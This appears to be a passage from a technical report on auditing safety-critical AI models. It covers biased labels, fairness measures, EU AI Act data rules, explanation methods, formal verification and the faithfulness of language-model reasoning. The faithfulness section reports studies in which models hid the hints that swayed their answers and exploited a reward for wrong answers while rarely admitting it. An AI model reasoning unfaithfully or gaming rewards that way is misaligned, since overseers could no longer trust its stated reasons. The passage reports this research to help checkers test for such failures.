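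Suppose a hospital's model raises an alarm when a patient's oxygen reading falls below 92%. Two patients have a true level of 90%, but the oximeter shows 90% for one and 93% for the other. The model processes both readings correctly, so it raises an alarm only for the first patient. If the hospital also used oximeter readings to label patients as "low oxygen", the second patient would count as healthy, and a test would record the missing alarm as a correct prediction. To find this error, a checker needs a more reliable measurement, such as oxygen measured directly in a blood sample.

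The first reports of the problem appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In 2013, the FDA recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones, but did not require it. Sleep Review reports on a study of the summaries the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Only 25% of those since 2016 contained any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. Some manufacturers may have done the tests without mentioning them, but a hospital relying on the summaries could not have known.

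In January 2025 the FDA issued *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, a draft with new recommendations for testing and labelling. Undark (2025) reports that manufacturers whose existing devices meet the new criteria could submit their data for review within 30 days, and that the FDA proposed publishing a list of the devices that passed. The recommendations would not be binding, and they do not cover oximeters sold for general wellness or sport. The guidance was still a draft in June 2026, according to the FDA's page on the devices. Until manufacturers publish results by skin tone, hospitals that feed oximeter readings into a model may have to check the readings against blood samples themselves.

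### Inspections that lead to more inspections

Food inspectors can visit only some restaurants, so some cities have tried using customers' complaints and online reviews to decide where to go. Altenburger and Ho (2019) show in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement* that targeting inspections with consumer data can disproportionately harm Asian restaurants. If diners are quicker to blame an Asian restaurant when they feel ill, its record will contain more complaints even if its kitchen is just as clean. A model trained on those complaints will send more inspectors there. This is the same problem of uneven reporting as at the North and South depots, except that here it comes from customers' prejudices.

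The extra inspections then produce more records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with one police officer, two areas and an urn of balls in two colours, one for each area. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn, which makes another visit to that area more likely.

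When both areas have the same crime rate, the officer never learns this. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, the visits eventually settle at a split between the areas, and any split is equally likely, including 90% to one area and 10% to the other. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, almost all visits eventually go to the area with the 11% rate. The officer can find crime only where they go, so the records seem to justify their choice of area.

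Crimes reported by residents don't depend on where the officer goes, so they weaken the loop. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for how much. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, it gives these results:

| Weight given to residents' reports | Share of visits to the 10% area | Share of visits to the 11% area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 38% | 62% |
| 50% | 46% | 54% |
| 100% | 48% | 52% |

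Only the last row matches the areas' real shares of crime. The formula also assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is. Restaurant complaints may not meet that assumption, and giving them more weight would then replace one bias with another.

Ensign and colleagues also show that changing the data fed into such a system can stop the loop without access to its inner workings. For the railway, a simple correction is to count failures per inspection rather than in total. Suppose it finds 13 failures in 130 inspections at North and seven in 70 at South. The totals make North look almost twice as risky, but inspectors found one failure per ten inspections at both depots. The comparison is fair only if inspectors choose bearings the same way at both depots. The railway can ensure this by choosing a tenth of its inspections at random and using only those to compare the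 depots.

Random inspections also made it possible to test whether better targeting would prevent injuries. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) once randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9%. They then used machine learning to estimate at which workplaces inspections would have prevented the most injuries. By choosing those workplaces, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries.

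Sending inspectors to the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. Expected injuries were a good proxy here for the injuries an inspection could prevent, but that may not be true elsewhere, since some dangerous workplaces may not improve after an inspection. The results are estimates from past data, because OSHA did not use the model to choose inspections.

Random selection does not correct for false injury records. According to an article from the Center for Progressive Reform, when OSHA targeted workplaces by injury rate alone, it visited many firms that followed the rules and missed others whose low rates came from inaccurate reporting. Firms that reported honestly could therefore face more inspections than firms that hid their injuries. An inspectorate using a model based on injury rates would also have to audit the injury records of some low-scoring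 firms.

### Three measures of fairness that conflict

Even with perfect labels and instruments, a checker has to decide what equal treatment means. Three common measures are equal miss rates, equal false alarm rates and *equal meaning of an alarm*, which requires the same share of alarms to be correct in each group.

Suppose a model scores 2,000 people in each of two groups. The base rate is 10% in the first group and 5% in the second. In both groups the model catches 80% of events and flags 5% of harmless cases:

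| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Real events | 200 | 100 |
| Events caught | 160 | 80 |
| Events missed | 40 | 20 |
| False alarms | 90 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 160 / 250 = 64% | 80 / 175 ≈ 46% |

The miss rates and false alarm rates are equal, but an alarm means less in the second group. More than half the people flagged in the second group are false alarms, compared with 36% in the first. Better engineering can't remove the conflict unless it makes the model perfect, because the quantities are linked:

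false alarm rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m),

where b is the base rate, v the share of alarms that are right and m the miss rate. If two groups have the same v and m but different base rates, their false alarm rates must differ. To make 64% of alarms right in the second group while still catching 80% of events, the model would need a false alarm rate of 2.4% there, less than half the rate in the first group. All three measures can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no false alarms, apart from the useless case of a model that catches nothing.

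This conflict was behind a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts used to predict whether people would reoffend. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints an account of the dispute by Loftus, Russell and colleagues. The news organisation ProPublica accused the supplier, Northpointe, of racial discrimination because the score's error rates differed by race. Northpointe replied that a given score meant the same for each group, and both claims could be true at once.

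The measure should depend on what an error does to the person or firm affected. If a missed alarm means a patient gets no treatment, the miss rate matters most. If an alarm leads to a penalty for a contractor, the false alarm rate matters more to contractors who have done nothing wrong. Staff who have to decide how urgently to respond need an alarm to mean the same thing whoever it concerns. The people responsible should choose the measure before they see the results, since otherwise they can pick whichever one makes the model look fair.

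None of the three can reveal a biased label. The cost model passed a test of equal meaning because that test used costs. At the depots, the uneven recording would look like a difference in base rates, and the railway could blame the resulting unfairness on arithmetic when poor recording at South caused it.

### Checking the model group by group

The checker first lists the groups that errors could harm and asks how their labels, measurements or chances of being inspected could differ. This means talking to people who know the work, such as nurses or mechanics. The list should include combinations of groups, because a model can work well on average for women and for older workers but poorly for older women.

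Next, the checker compares the scores with an outcome closer to the one that matters, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with health. The railway could strip a random sample of wheelsets from each contractor. The checker then calculates each group's miss rate, false alarm rate and share of alarms that are correct, at the threshold in use, and publishes the counts because percentages alone may not show how little evidence there is.

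The model missed four of the smaller contractor's ten failures, but with so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for that miss rate runs from 12% to 74%. If the model were equally good for both contractors, at least four of the six misses would fall on the smaller one only about 0.5% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, although its size is very uncertain. The evidence would be weaker if the railway had found this difference after dividing its bearings in 20 unrelated ways, because the chance of at least one such result would be about 10%.

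A small group can also look safe only because there is too little evidence about it. If the model had caught all ten failures, its true miss rate for the smaller contractor could still have been as high as 26%. To show a miss rate below 10% for that contractor alone, the railway would again need the model to catch 29 failures in a row, which would take about three years. One year of scores is enough to check the false alarm rate, as it is for the whole fleet.

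The checker can combine several years of data if neither the model nor the equipment has changed. It can also pull each small group's estimate towards the overall rate. If the railway gives the overall 10% rate the same weight as 20 extra failures, the smaller contractor's estimated miss rate becomes (4 + 2) / (10 + 20) = 20%. This avoids overreacting to a few unlucky cases, but it can make a real problem look smaller. The railway should publish the original 40% beside the adjusted 20%, and could run some of the contractor's bearings to failure on a test rig.

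When checking for bias between groups of people, the checker may not know who belongs to which group. Leaving race or sex out of the inputs doesn't prevent bias, just as leaving out the depot's name didn't, and leaving them out of all records makes bias harder to find. The most direct solution is to ask a sample of people to volunteer their group, and to check whether those who refuse differ from the rest. Some checkers instead infer the group from names or addresses, but putting people in the wrong group tends to hide differences between groups. If the true miss rates are 30% and 10%, and a fifth of the people placed in each group really belong to the other, the measured rates would be 26% and 14%, a gap of 12 percentage points instead of 20. If the mistakes are related to the outcome, the gap could also look too large.

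Someone who doesn't know which group each person belongs to can still test a model for unfairness by comparing its recommendations for two inputs that differ in one respect. Kusner and Loftus, in an essay that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint, suggest giving two patient profiles names associated with different ethnic groups. They warn that this test can underestimate discrimination, because few things are as easy to change as a name. For example, a model that ignored names would pass the test but could still underestimate the needs of people who had received less care.

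### Choosing a remedy

If the label is wrong, the best remedy is usually a better label, because it fixes the cause and still lets the model apply the same rule to everyone. Obermeyer and colleagues needed medical knowledge and detailed health records to produce their new label. There is also often more than one reasonable choice. A new label can make the model worse at its old task. In their experiment, patients selected by predicted chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of costs, compared with 16.5% for patients selected by predicted cost, so an insurer mainly interested in saving money might resist the new label.

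Reweighting keeps the old labels but makes some records count more in training. The railway could count each recorded failure at South twice, because staff there record only half of all failures, and each one at North 1.11 times. The weighted totals would then be 30 failures at each depot. This works only if the railway can estimate the recording rates reliably and the recorded failures resemble the missing ones. Giving more weight to a few records also makes the model more sensitive to anything unusual in them. Reweighting would not have fixed the hospital model, because giving Black patients' records more weight would only have taught it to predict their costs more accurately.

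A related method trains the model with the group as an input, so that other inputs are less likely to act as stand-ins for it. To score a case, the method averages the model's predictions over all groups, regardless of the case's actual group. Altenburger and Ho found that this may work poorly when the groups differ greatly in their other inputs. The model then has to make predictions for combinations that were rare or absent in its training data, and common machine-learning techniques make the problem worse.

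Setting a separate threshold for each group is the quickest remedy, since it doesn't require retraining. In the earlier example, the operator could raise the threshold for the second group. Suppose this cut that group's false alarms from 95 to 38, but also cut the events caught from 80 to 68. About 64% of alarms would then be correct in both groups, but the second group's miss rate would rise from 20% to 32%. This would be a poor trade-off if a missed event could kill someone.

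Separate thresholds carry the greatest legal risk, because two people with the same score can be treated differently based on their race or sex. Loftus and colleagues note that the law forbids this in some cases. Whether it is legal depends on the country and the decision, so an operator should get legal advice before using group membership to set thresholds, and often before using it in training. A separate threshold for a type of bearing doesn't raise this problem, although the railway would still have to explain to a contractor why its wheelsets were called in more often.

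Sometimes no adjustment is good enough. If the bearing model can't detect failures in wheelsets with a certain grease, the railway can exclude those wheelsets from the model's operating domain and inspect them by mileage until it has better data. This takes workshop time, but it is safer than relying on an average that doesn't apply to them.

### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act asks

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data behind AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the text after the changes of July 2026, which also postponed the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028. Article 10 covers training, validation and testing data. It requires developers to:

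- document where the data came from and how they prepared and labelled them
- state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent
- look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs
- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases
- identify gaps in the data and how to address them.

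The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used, and reflect the places and conditions of use.

Article 10's requirement to state assumptions would apply to a cost label, and its mention of outputs that influence inputs describes the inspection loop. But the article sets no maximum difference between groups and doesn't specify which of the three fairness measures to use. A developer could meet its requirements with a model whose alarms are right 64% of the time in one group and 46% in another, provided the difference was not illegal discrimination. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's performance for specific groups when appropriate, so a buyer could at least see the difference.

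To measure such differences, developers may need data on race, health or other matters that European privacy law protects. A new Article 4a in the amended Act allows them to use such data in exceptional cases. The processing must be strictly necessary, other data must be inadequate, and the developer must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once the bias is corrected. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the developers and users of other AI systems, but doesn't oblige them to check for bias in this way. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the extension on the grounds that how an organisation uses a system can also cause bias.

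Privacy advocates disagree about how far this should go. Before the law passed, Europe's data protection authorities recommended keeping the strict necessity test, National Law Review reports, and lawmakers kept it. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) still argues that the changes weaken or complicate the safeguards for sensitive data. The safeguards may hinder outside checks, because Article 4a forbids giving other parties access to sensitive data processed under it. An operator might therefore have to run the comparison itself and give the outside checker only the counts for each group.

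## What explanations and traceable reasoning can establish

A contractor whose wheelsets the model flags more often than other firms' will want to know why. The railway might reply that every recommendation is traceable, but people use "traceable" to mean very different things. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* uses it for the usual links between requirements and tests. AVweb reports that Kairós Aeroespacial, which is developing an AI tool to help flight crews compare options, intends to let crews trace the tool's reasoning. A supplier could provide either kind of traceability without the other.

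### Four meanings of traceability

Suppose the model gives one of the railway's oldest bearings a 15% chance of failing within the month and recommends withdrawing the wheelset. People might offer any of four things as proof that this recommendation is traceable:

| What they offer | In this case | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record of what the system computed | The readings, model version, score and threshold | Did these inputs produce this score? | Why they did, and whether the score is any good |
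| A link from requirement to evidence | The 10% limit on misses, the risk behind it and the test results | Why does the railway rely on this model at all? | Whether the model is right about this bearing |
| An account of how the model reached its output | How heat and vibration combined to give 15% | What would change the score? | Whether the bearing is failing |
| Reasons stated in words | "Vibration has risen since January" | What can a mechanic check on the bearing? | Whether those reasons had anything to do with the score |

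The record of the computation is the easiest to check. An engineer can run the stored version of the model on the stored readings and see whether it outputs 15% again. If it doesn't, either another version was running or the record lacks an input. The engineer may also notice that the sensor reported 95 degrees on a day when the neighbouring bearings were at 40. These checks can't establish that the model is useful, since a useless model can have an equally complete record.

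The trace from requirement to evidence connects the tolerable number of derailments to the 10% limit, and that limit to the 29 failures caught in a row. This trace is the same for every bearing, so it can't help a mechanic decide about a particular one.

Reasons stated in words are easily mistaken for an account of how the model reached its output. A mechanic who reads that vibration has risen since January can check the claim and find it true, even if the model's score came almost entirely from mileage. The mechanic may then wrongly conclude that the model is good at detecting vibration faults.

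### EASA's two audiences for explanations

EASA sorts explanations by who needs them. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information", in suitable detail and at the right time, about how an application produces its results.

*Operational explainability* serves the people who use the system, such as pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers. They sometimes have only seconds to judge whether a recommendation is appropriate, so EASA allows a shorter explanation, or one given afterwards, when time is critical. *Development and post-operations explainability* serves engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. They want far more detail because they are looking for bias, inputs on which the model performs poorly, and the relation between inputs and outputs. These explanations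 may cover the whole model or a single output.

At the railway, a mechanic with only ten minutes needs to know that the bearing is hot and vibrating, while an engineer studying missed failures needs to know how the model treats vibration on every type of wagon. Only a trial with mechanics can show whether the explanation improves their decisions.

EASA also asks developers to ensure that explanations for users are valid. Its concept paper suggests ways to show that most of the neighbouring objectives are met, but none for this one. The paper makes confidence in the model's performance a precondition for explainability, which it calls impractical otherwise.

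In June, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of the concept paper that also covers operations with no human user present, and took comments until 12 August. For a September conference, EASA (2026) described the aim broadly as giving users, organisations and authorities the information they need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. Developers still have to find their own way to show that an explanation is true.

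### Models simple enough to read

An operator can avoid doubtful explanations by choosing a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules, a formula with a dozen weights, or a sum of curves with one curve for each input. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using such models when a wrong decision can seriously harm someone.

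A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a second method produces afterwards. Rudin notes that if such an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model, and the original would be unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

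Even an explanation that makes the same predictions as a model may calculate them differently. ProPublica fitted a simple formula, with race as one of its inputs, to the COMPAS reoffending scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS doesn't seem to follow such a simple formula, and may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica's formula described a pattern in the scores but did not show how COMPAS calculates them.

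Rudin also rejects the idea that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions about how it had arisen, which improved the predictions significantly. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that three rules using only age and past crimes predict reoffending equally well. Models with fewer inputs also leave less room for clerical error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake.

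Other studies find that readable models lose some accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which readable models were only slightly less accurate than opaque combinations of models. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found an average AUROC of 0.917 for four kinds of black-box model and 0.900 for a readable sum of curves. The railway would have to compare the models' misses at its own threshold to know whether such a gap matters.

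Rudin's claim about accuracy is also strongest for tables of meaningful inputs, such as age and mileage. She accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, where neural networks have a large advantage. A raw vibration signal is closer to an image than to a table.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) accepts that readable models can often match opaque ones but objects that building them takes considerable expert work. Rudin's New York project is an example, since the team improved its model by repeatedly correcting the data. A national railway could probably afford such work for a model that affects derailments, but a small operator might have to use whatever models suppliers sell.

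Models of a readable type aren't always easy to understand, either. In a study of public policy decisions, Bell and colleagues found that readable models were not inherently easier to explain, according to the same 2025 review. Simplicity also doesn't help if the supplier keeps the model secret, as Epic did with its first sepsis model. Rudin thinks only policy can fix this, because companies profit from selling predictions that customers can't reproduce.

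Reading a model also can't show that its training data were sound. A formula trained on the North and South depots' records could be perfectly clear and still overrate North's risk.

### How Shapley values share out a score

*SHAP*, a common post-hoc method, uses Lloyd Shapley's 1953 formula for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP treats the inputs as the members and the difference between this bearing's score and a baseline as the winnings.

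Suppose the model gives the railway's oldest bearings a 1% risk with neither warning sign, 3% with heat alone, 5% with vibration alone and 15% with both. The flagged bearing has both, so there are 14 percentage points to divide between them. If heat is added first, it raises the risk by 2 points, from 1% to 3%. If it is added after vibration, it raises the risk by 10 points, from 5% to 15%. Heat gets the average, which is 6 points. Vibration adds 4 points if it is added first and 12 if it is added after heat, so it gets the remaining 8.

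With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order. The credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summed over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in the set, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S count. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, each fraction is one half. Twelve inputs have 4,096 possible sets and 30 have over a billion, so for most kinds of model the software uses a sample of them.

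These credits hide how inputs interact. The table compares the railway's model with another one:

| | Neither sign | Heat only | Vibration only | Both | Credit for heat | Credit for vibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway's model | 1% | 3% | 5% | 15% | 6 | 8 |
| Other model | 1% | 7% | 9% | 15% | 6 | 8 |

In the other model, heat always adds 6 points and vibration always adds 8. In the railway's model, heat alone adds 2 points, vibration alone adds 4, and the two together add another 8. Shapley's formula splits those 8 points equally, so the two models get identical explanations. A mechanic who sees 6 points attributed to heat might expect the bearing to score 9% if it were cool, which is right for the other model, but the railway's model would give 5%. Software can report interactions separately, but 12 inputs form 66 pairs to review.

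Correlated inputs cause another problem, because the software has to substitute a value for any input it leaves out. Suppose one bearing in ten is hot, and the hot bearings are the only ones that vibrate. A third model uses only heat and scores hot bearings at 12% and all others at 2%, so the average score is 3%. For a hot, vibrating bearing, the software then has to divide the 9-point difference from the average among the inputs.

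The software might replace a missing temperature with that of a randomly chosen bearing. Heat then gets all 9 points and vibration gets none, which matches how this model works. To calculate this, however, the software has to score hot bearings that don't vibrate. No such bearings exist, and a complicated model may give nonsense scores for them. The software could instead take the missing temperature only from bearings that vibrate equally. Vibration alone then indicates that the bearing is hot, so heat and vibration get 4.5 points each, even though the model doesn't use vibration.

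An explanation should therefore state how the software filled in missing inputs. Selbæk and Hammer used tree-based models to compare two versions of SHAP that differ in this way, and found practically no difference in how well the explanations reproduced the models. But they averaged the credits over many cases, so the two versions could still give different explanations for a particular bearing.

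### Tests of explanation methods

One test is to damage a model and see whether its explanations change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using maps that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could memorise without learning anything general. In both cases, a map that reflected what the network had learned should have changed a great deal.

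Some methods passed, but the maps from two popular ones, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without having learned anything. Users could easily have found these maps convincing because outlines tend to fall on the object in the picture. In a similar example from Rudin, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a dog. A map that passes the randomisation test depends on the network but may still describe it wrongly.

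Explanation methods can also be compared with each other. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues applied six methods to tables, text and images. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and sometimes about whether an input raised or lowered the score. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had seen such disagreements at work, and many had no principled way to resolve them. Disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong. The two versions of SHAP, for example, can differ because they answer different questions. But disagreement does let an operator or supplier choose the explanation that suits them.

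Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. It applies to methods, such as SHAP, whose credits add up to the difference between the score and its average, and whose credits for a sum of models equal the sum of the credits for each model. For sufficiently flexible models, these methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the score would respond to a change in an input.

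Suppose two models score bearings using only temperature. Both have an average score of 2%, and both give 5% to a bearing at 70 degrees, so temperature must get 3 points of credit in each. At 75 degrees, one model gives 8% and the other gives 1%. The 3 points therefore don't show whether a hotter bearing would score higher or lower.

The theorem proves that SHAP fails on some models, but not that it fails on most models in practice. For a formula that adds up weighted inputs, the credits do show which way the score will move. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. For example, an engineer who wants to know the score at 75 degrees can enter that value.

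Selbæk and Hammer test explanations by using them to rebuild the model's predictions. They take the effect that an explanation assigns to each input, add up the effects for a new case, and compare the total with the model's output. They fit only an overall level, so fitting can't make up for a poor explanation. Their measure, R², is 1 when the rebuilt predictions match the model's output perfectly and 0 when they are no better than always predicting the model's average output.

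They applied this to 13 real data sets and four kinds of model. SHAP scored 0.80 on average. Partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one input varies, scored 0.70, and a variant designed for correlated inputs scored 0.71. LIME, which fits a simple formula around each case, scored 0.54. When the researchers scrambled the explanations, all the scores fell below zero, so the test responds to what the explanations contain. Much of LIME's low score was due to scale, and rescaling each effect raised it to 0.76.

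A score of 0.80 means the explanation leaves out about a fifth of the variation in the model's predictions. Some of that may be interaction, which no sum of separate effects can capture. Correlation between inputs also lowered some scores. On artificial data with inputs correlated at 0.85, partial dependence plots reproduced tree-based models well, scoring around 0.9, but scored only 0.54 for a neural network. Selbæk and Hammer suspect, but did not test, that the plots rely on combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur, where neural networks can give extreme answers.

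They also checked some common measures of explanation quality. Two of them reward explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, and both scored damaged explanations higher than intact ones. A supplier who reports a high score may therefore have shown only that its explanations concentrate on a few inputs.

The test averages explanations of single cases into curves, so it doesn't show whether the explanation of a particular alarm is right. It also measures how much information a formula can extract from an explanation, which may differ from how much a person understands from it.

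Suppliers may also have a reason to cheat. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that discriminated by race on realistic cases but not on the unnatural ones that LIME and SHAP create to probe a model. The explanations therefore made the model look harmless. A checker who suspects this should compare the model's outputs on pairs of realistic cases.

### What formal verification proves

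*Formal verification* mathematically proves that a model has a stated property for every input in a range, including untested ones.

Suppose a network takes one input, x, the temperature difference between a bearing and its neighbour, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The network has two units. One outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The score is the sum of the two outputs, and the railway wants to prove that the score never exceeds 1.5.

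A quick method calculates limits for each unit's output separately. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so the score can't exceed 2, but that limit is too high to prove the claim. The verification software then splits the problem into two cases. If x is positive, the second unit gives 0 and the score is at most 1. If x is negative or zero, the first unit gives 0 and the score is again at most 1. The two cases cover every possible input, so the claim is proved. Testing could check only some of the infinitely many values between −1 and 1.

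Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the software has to rule out most of them without examining each one. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues did this for networks of that size that were developed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The designers wanted to replace a table of about two gigabytes with 45 small networks. Each network takes the positions and speeds of two aircraft and either reports no conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

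The researchers checked ten properties. For example, they proved that one of the networks always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, within limits they had defined. They disproved another property, which was that a network that had advised a weak left turn would either keep that advice or report no conflict when the aircraft were far apart in height. The software found an input for which the network did neither. On some other questions, the software ran out of time.

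A proof like this covers only the network. It doesn't show that the sensors measured the other aircraft's position correctly, that the pilot or autopilot turned in time, or that the stated properties are enough to prevent collisions. The usual proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round their results. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) used this difference to find inputs that broke properties other people's software had supposedly proved.

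Someone also has to write down the property to be proved. Collision avoidance suits the method because its designers can describe dangerous encounters in terms of distance, angle and speed. The railway could ask for proof that the bearing model's score never falls when temperature rises and everything else stays the same. For the dozen-weight formula, a positive weight on temperature proves this. But the railway can't express its main requirement, flagging bearings that are about to fail, in that form. Adelard identifies this lack of specified behaviour, along with opaque decision-making, as a reason hazard analysis of AI is so difficult.

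Verification software has become much faster since 2017. VNN-COMP, a competition between verification tools, has run every year since 2020, and its 2022 problems included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But those problems concerned small changes to the pixels of particular images, whereas the ACAS Xu proofs covered whole ranges of encounters. This progress is consistent with the National Academies' 2025 conclusion that formal methods don't scale to large networks, because a proof about one image doesn't cover other images. If a supplier says in 2026 that it has formally verified a large model, the buyer should ask which property it proved and over which inputs.

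### Whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

Large language models can write out reasons for their answers. If the FAA used one to match incident reports to its risk models, as it proposed in 2024, reviewers would read those reasons. Researchers call the reasons *faithful* if they reflect what led to the answer. To test this, they add something to the question that changes the answer and check whether the stated reasons mention it.

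In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations mention the biases that influence their answers. In one test, the researchers reordered the options in the worked examples given with each question so that the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and the models' accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

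Newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave two such models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, or the answer itself hidden in the question's data. When the hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

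The same researchers also trained models on tasks that rewarded a wrong answer if it matched a hint. The models learned to exploit this in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

These experiments used hints so simple that the models could follow them without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that written reasoning reveals much more when a task is too hard to do without it. A calculation the model needs to reach its answer is therefore better evidence than a general justification. The models in the Anthropic study are several generations old, so its percentages may not apply to current ones, but a checker can repeat the test on any model.

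*Pando* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment in which researchers plant a known decision rule in each model. Some models give only a yes-or-no decision. Others learn to add a short rationale, which either matches the planted rule or is systematically misleading. Because the researchers know the rule, they can measure whether examining a model's internal workings helps predict its decisions on new inputs.

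*Pando* also proves that if questioning a model already brings out a sufficient description of its rule, looking inside the model can't improve predictions of its decisions. When a method that looks inside appears to succeed, it may therefore only have been a better way of getting the model to describe itself. The misleading models are harder to check because they give confident but false rationales. They also write the rationale after the decision, so it can't have influenced the decision.

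A checker could use the same idea on incident reports. Suppose the checker changes only the airline's name in 200 reports, and the model files 20 of them under a different heading. If the stated reasons mention the airline in three of those 20 cases, the explanations included its influence only 15% of the time. The checker should first run the unchanged reports twice, because a language model's answers may vary by chance. Kairós could test its cockpit tool similarly, for example by changing the order of the options given to the tool.

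### A minimum standard for a traceable recommendation

A recommendation that affects safety should count as traceable only if somebody who had no part in it can find out:

- what inputs the model received, how the system filled any gaps, and which version, score and threshold it used, in enough detail to rerun the case and get the same score
- whether the case lay within the operating domain
- which requirement the model had to meet, and how many real events the supporting test included
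- how the score changes when someone alters the inputs that supposedly caused it and reruns the model
- who or what wrote any reasons in words, and how anyone tested whether they were faithful
- what the responsible person decided, and why.

Rerunning the model on the flagged bearing might give scores of 15% with the recorded readings, 5% with a normal temperature, 3% with normal vibration and 1% with both normal. These scores are more useful to an engineer than Shapley credits of 6 and 8, because they show that the combination of temperature and vibration matters. With a dozen inputs, the engineer could change each one separately and then try the pairs that mechanics consider plausible, leaving out combinations that don't occur on real bearings.

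A supplier can meet this standard without revealing the model's weights if it keeps old versions and reruns cases on request, ideally with the checker watching. If the supplier refuses, the railway can't show how the model produced the score and should not describe the recommendation as traceable. The railway might still use the model if tests supported it and the trackside detector limited the harm from a miss.

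The railway should keep the same records for bearings that the model did not flag. If one of them fails, there will be no recommendation to trace, but people will want to know why the score was so low.

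## Testing whether human review catches the model's errors

Operators can test whether human reviewers notice a model's bad advice, just as they test the model. They often answer doubts about a model by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, for example, Phillip Buckendorf, who heads the company behind SMART, calls the traffic manager "the decider" and "the judge". That authority lets the manager refuse bad advice, but it doesn't show that the manager will notice it.

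### What a reviewer needs

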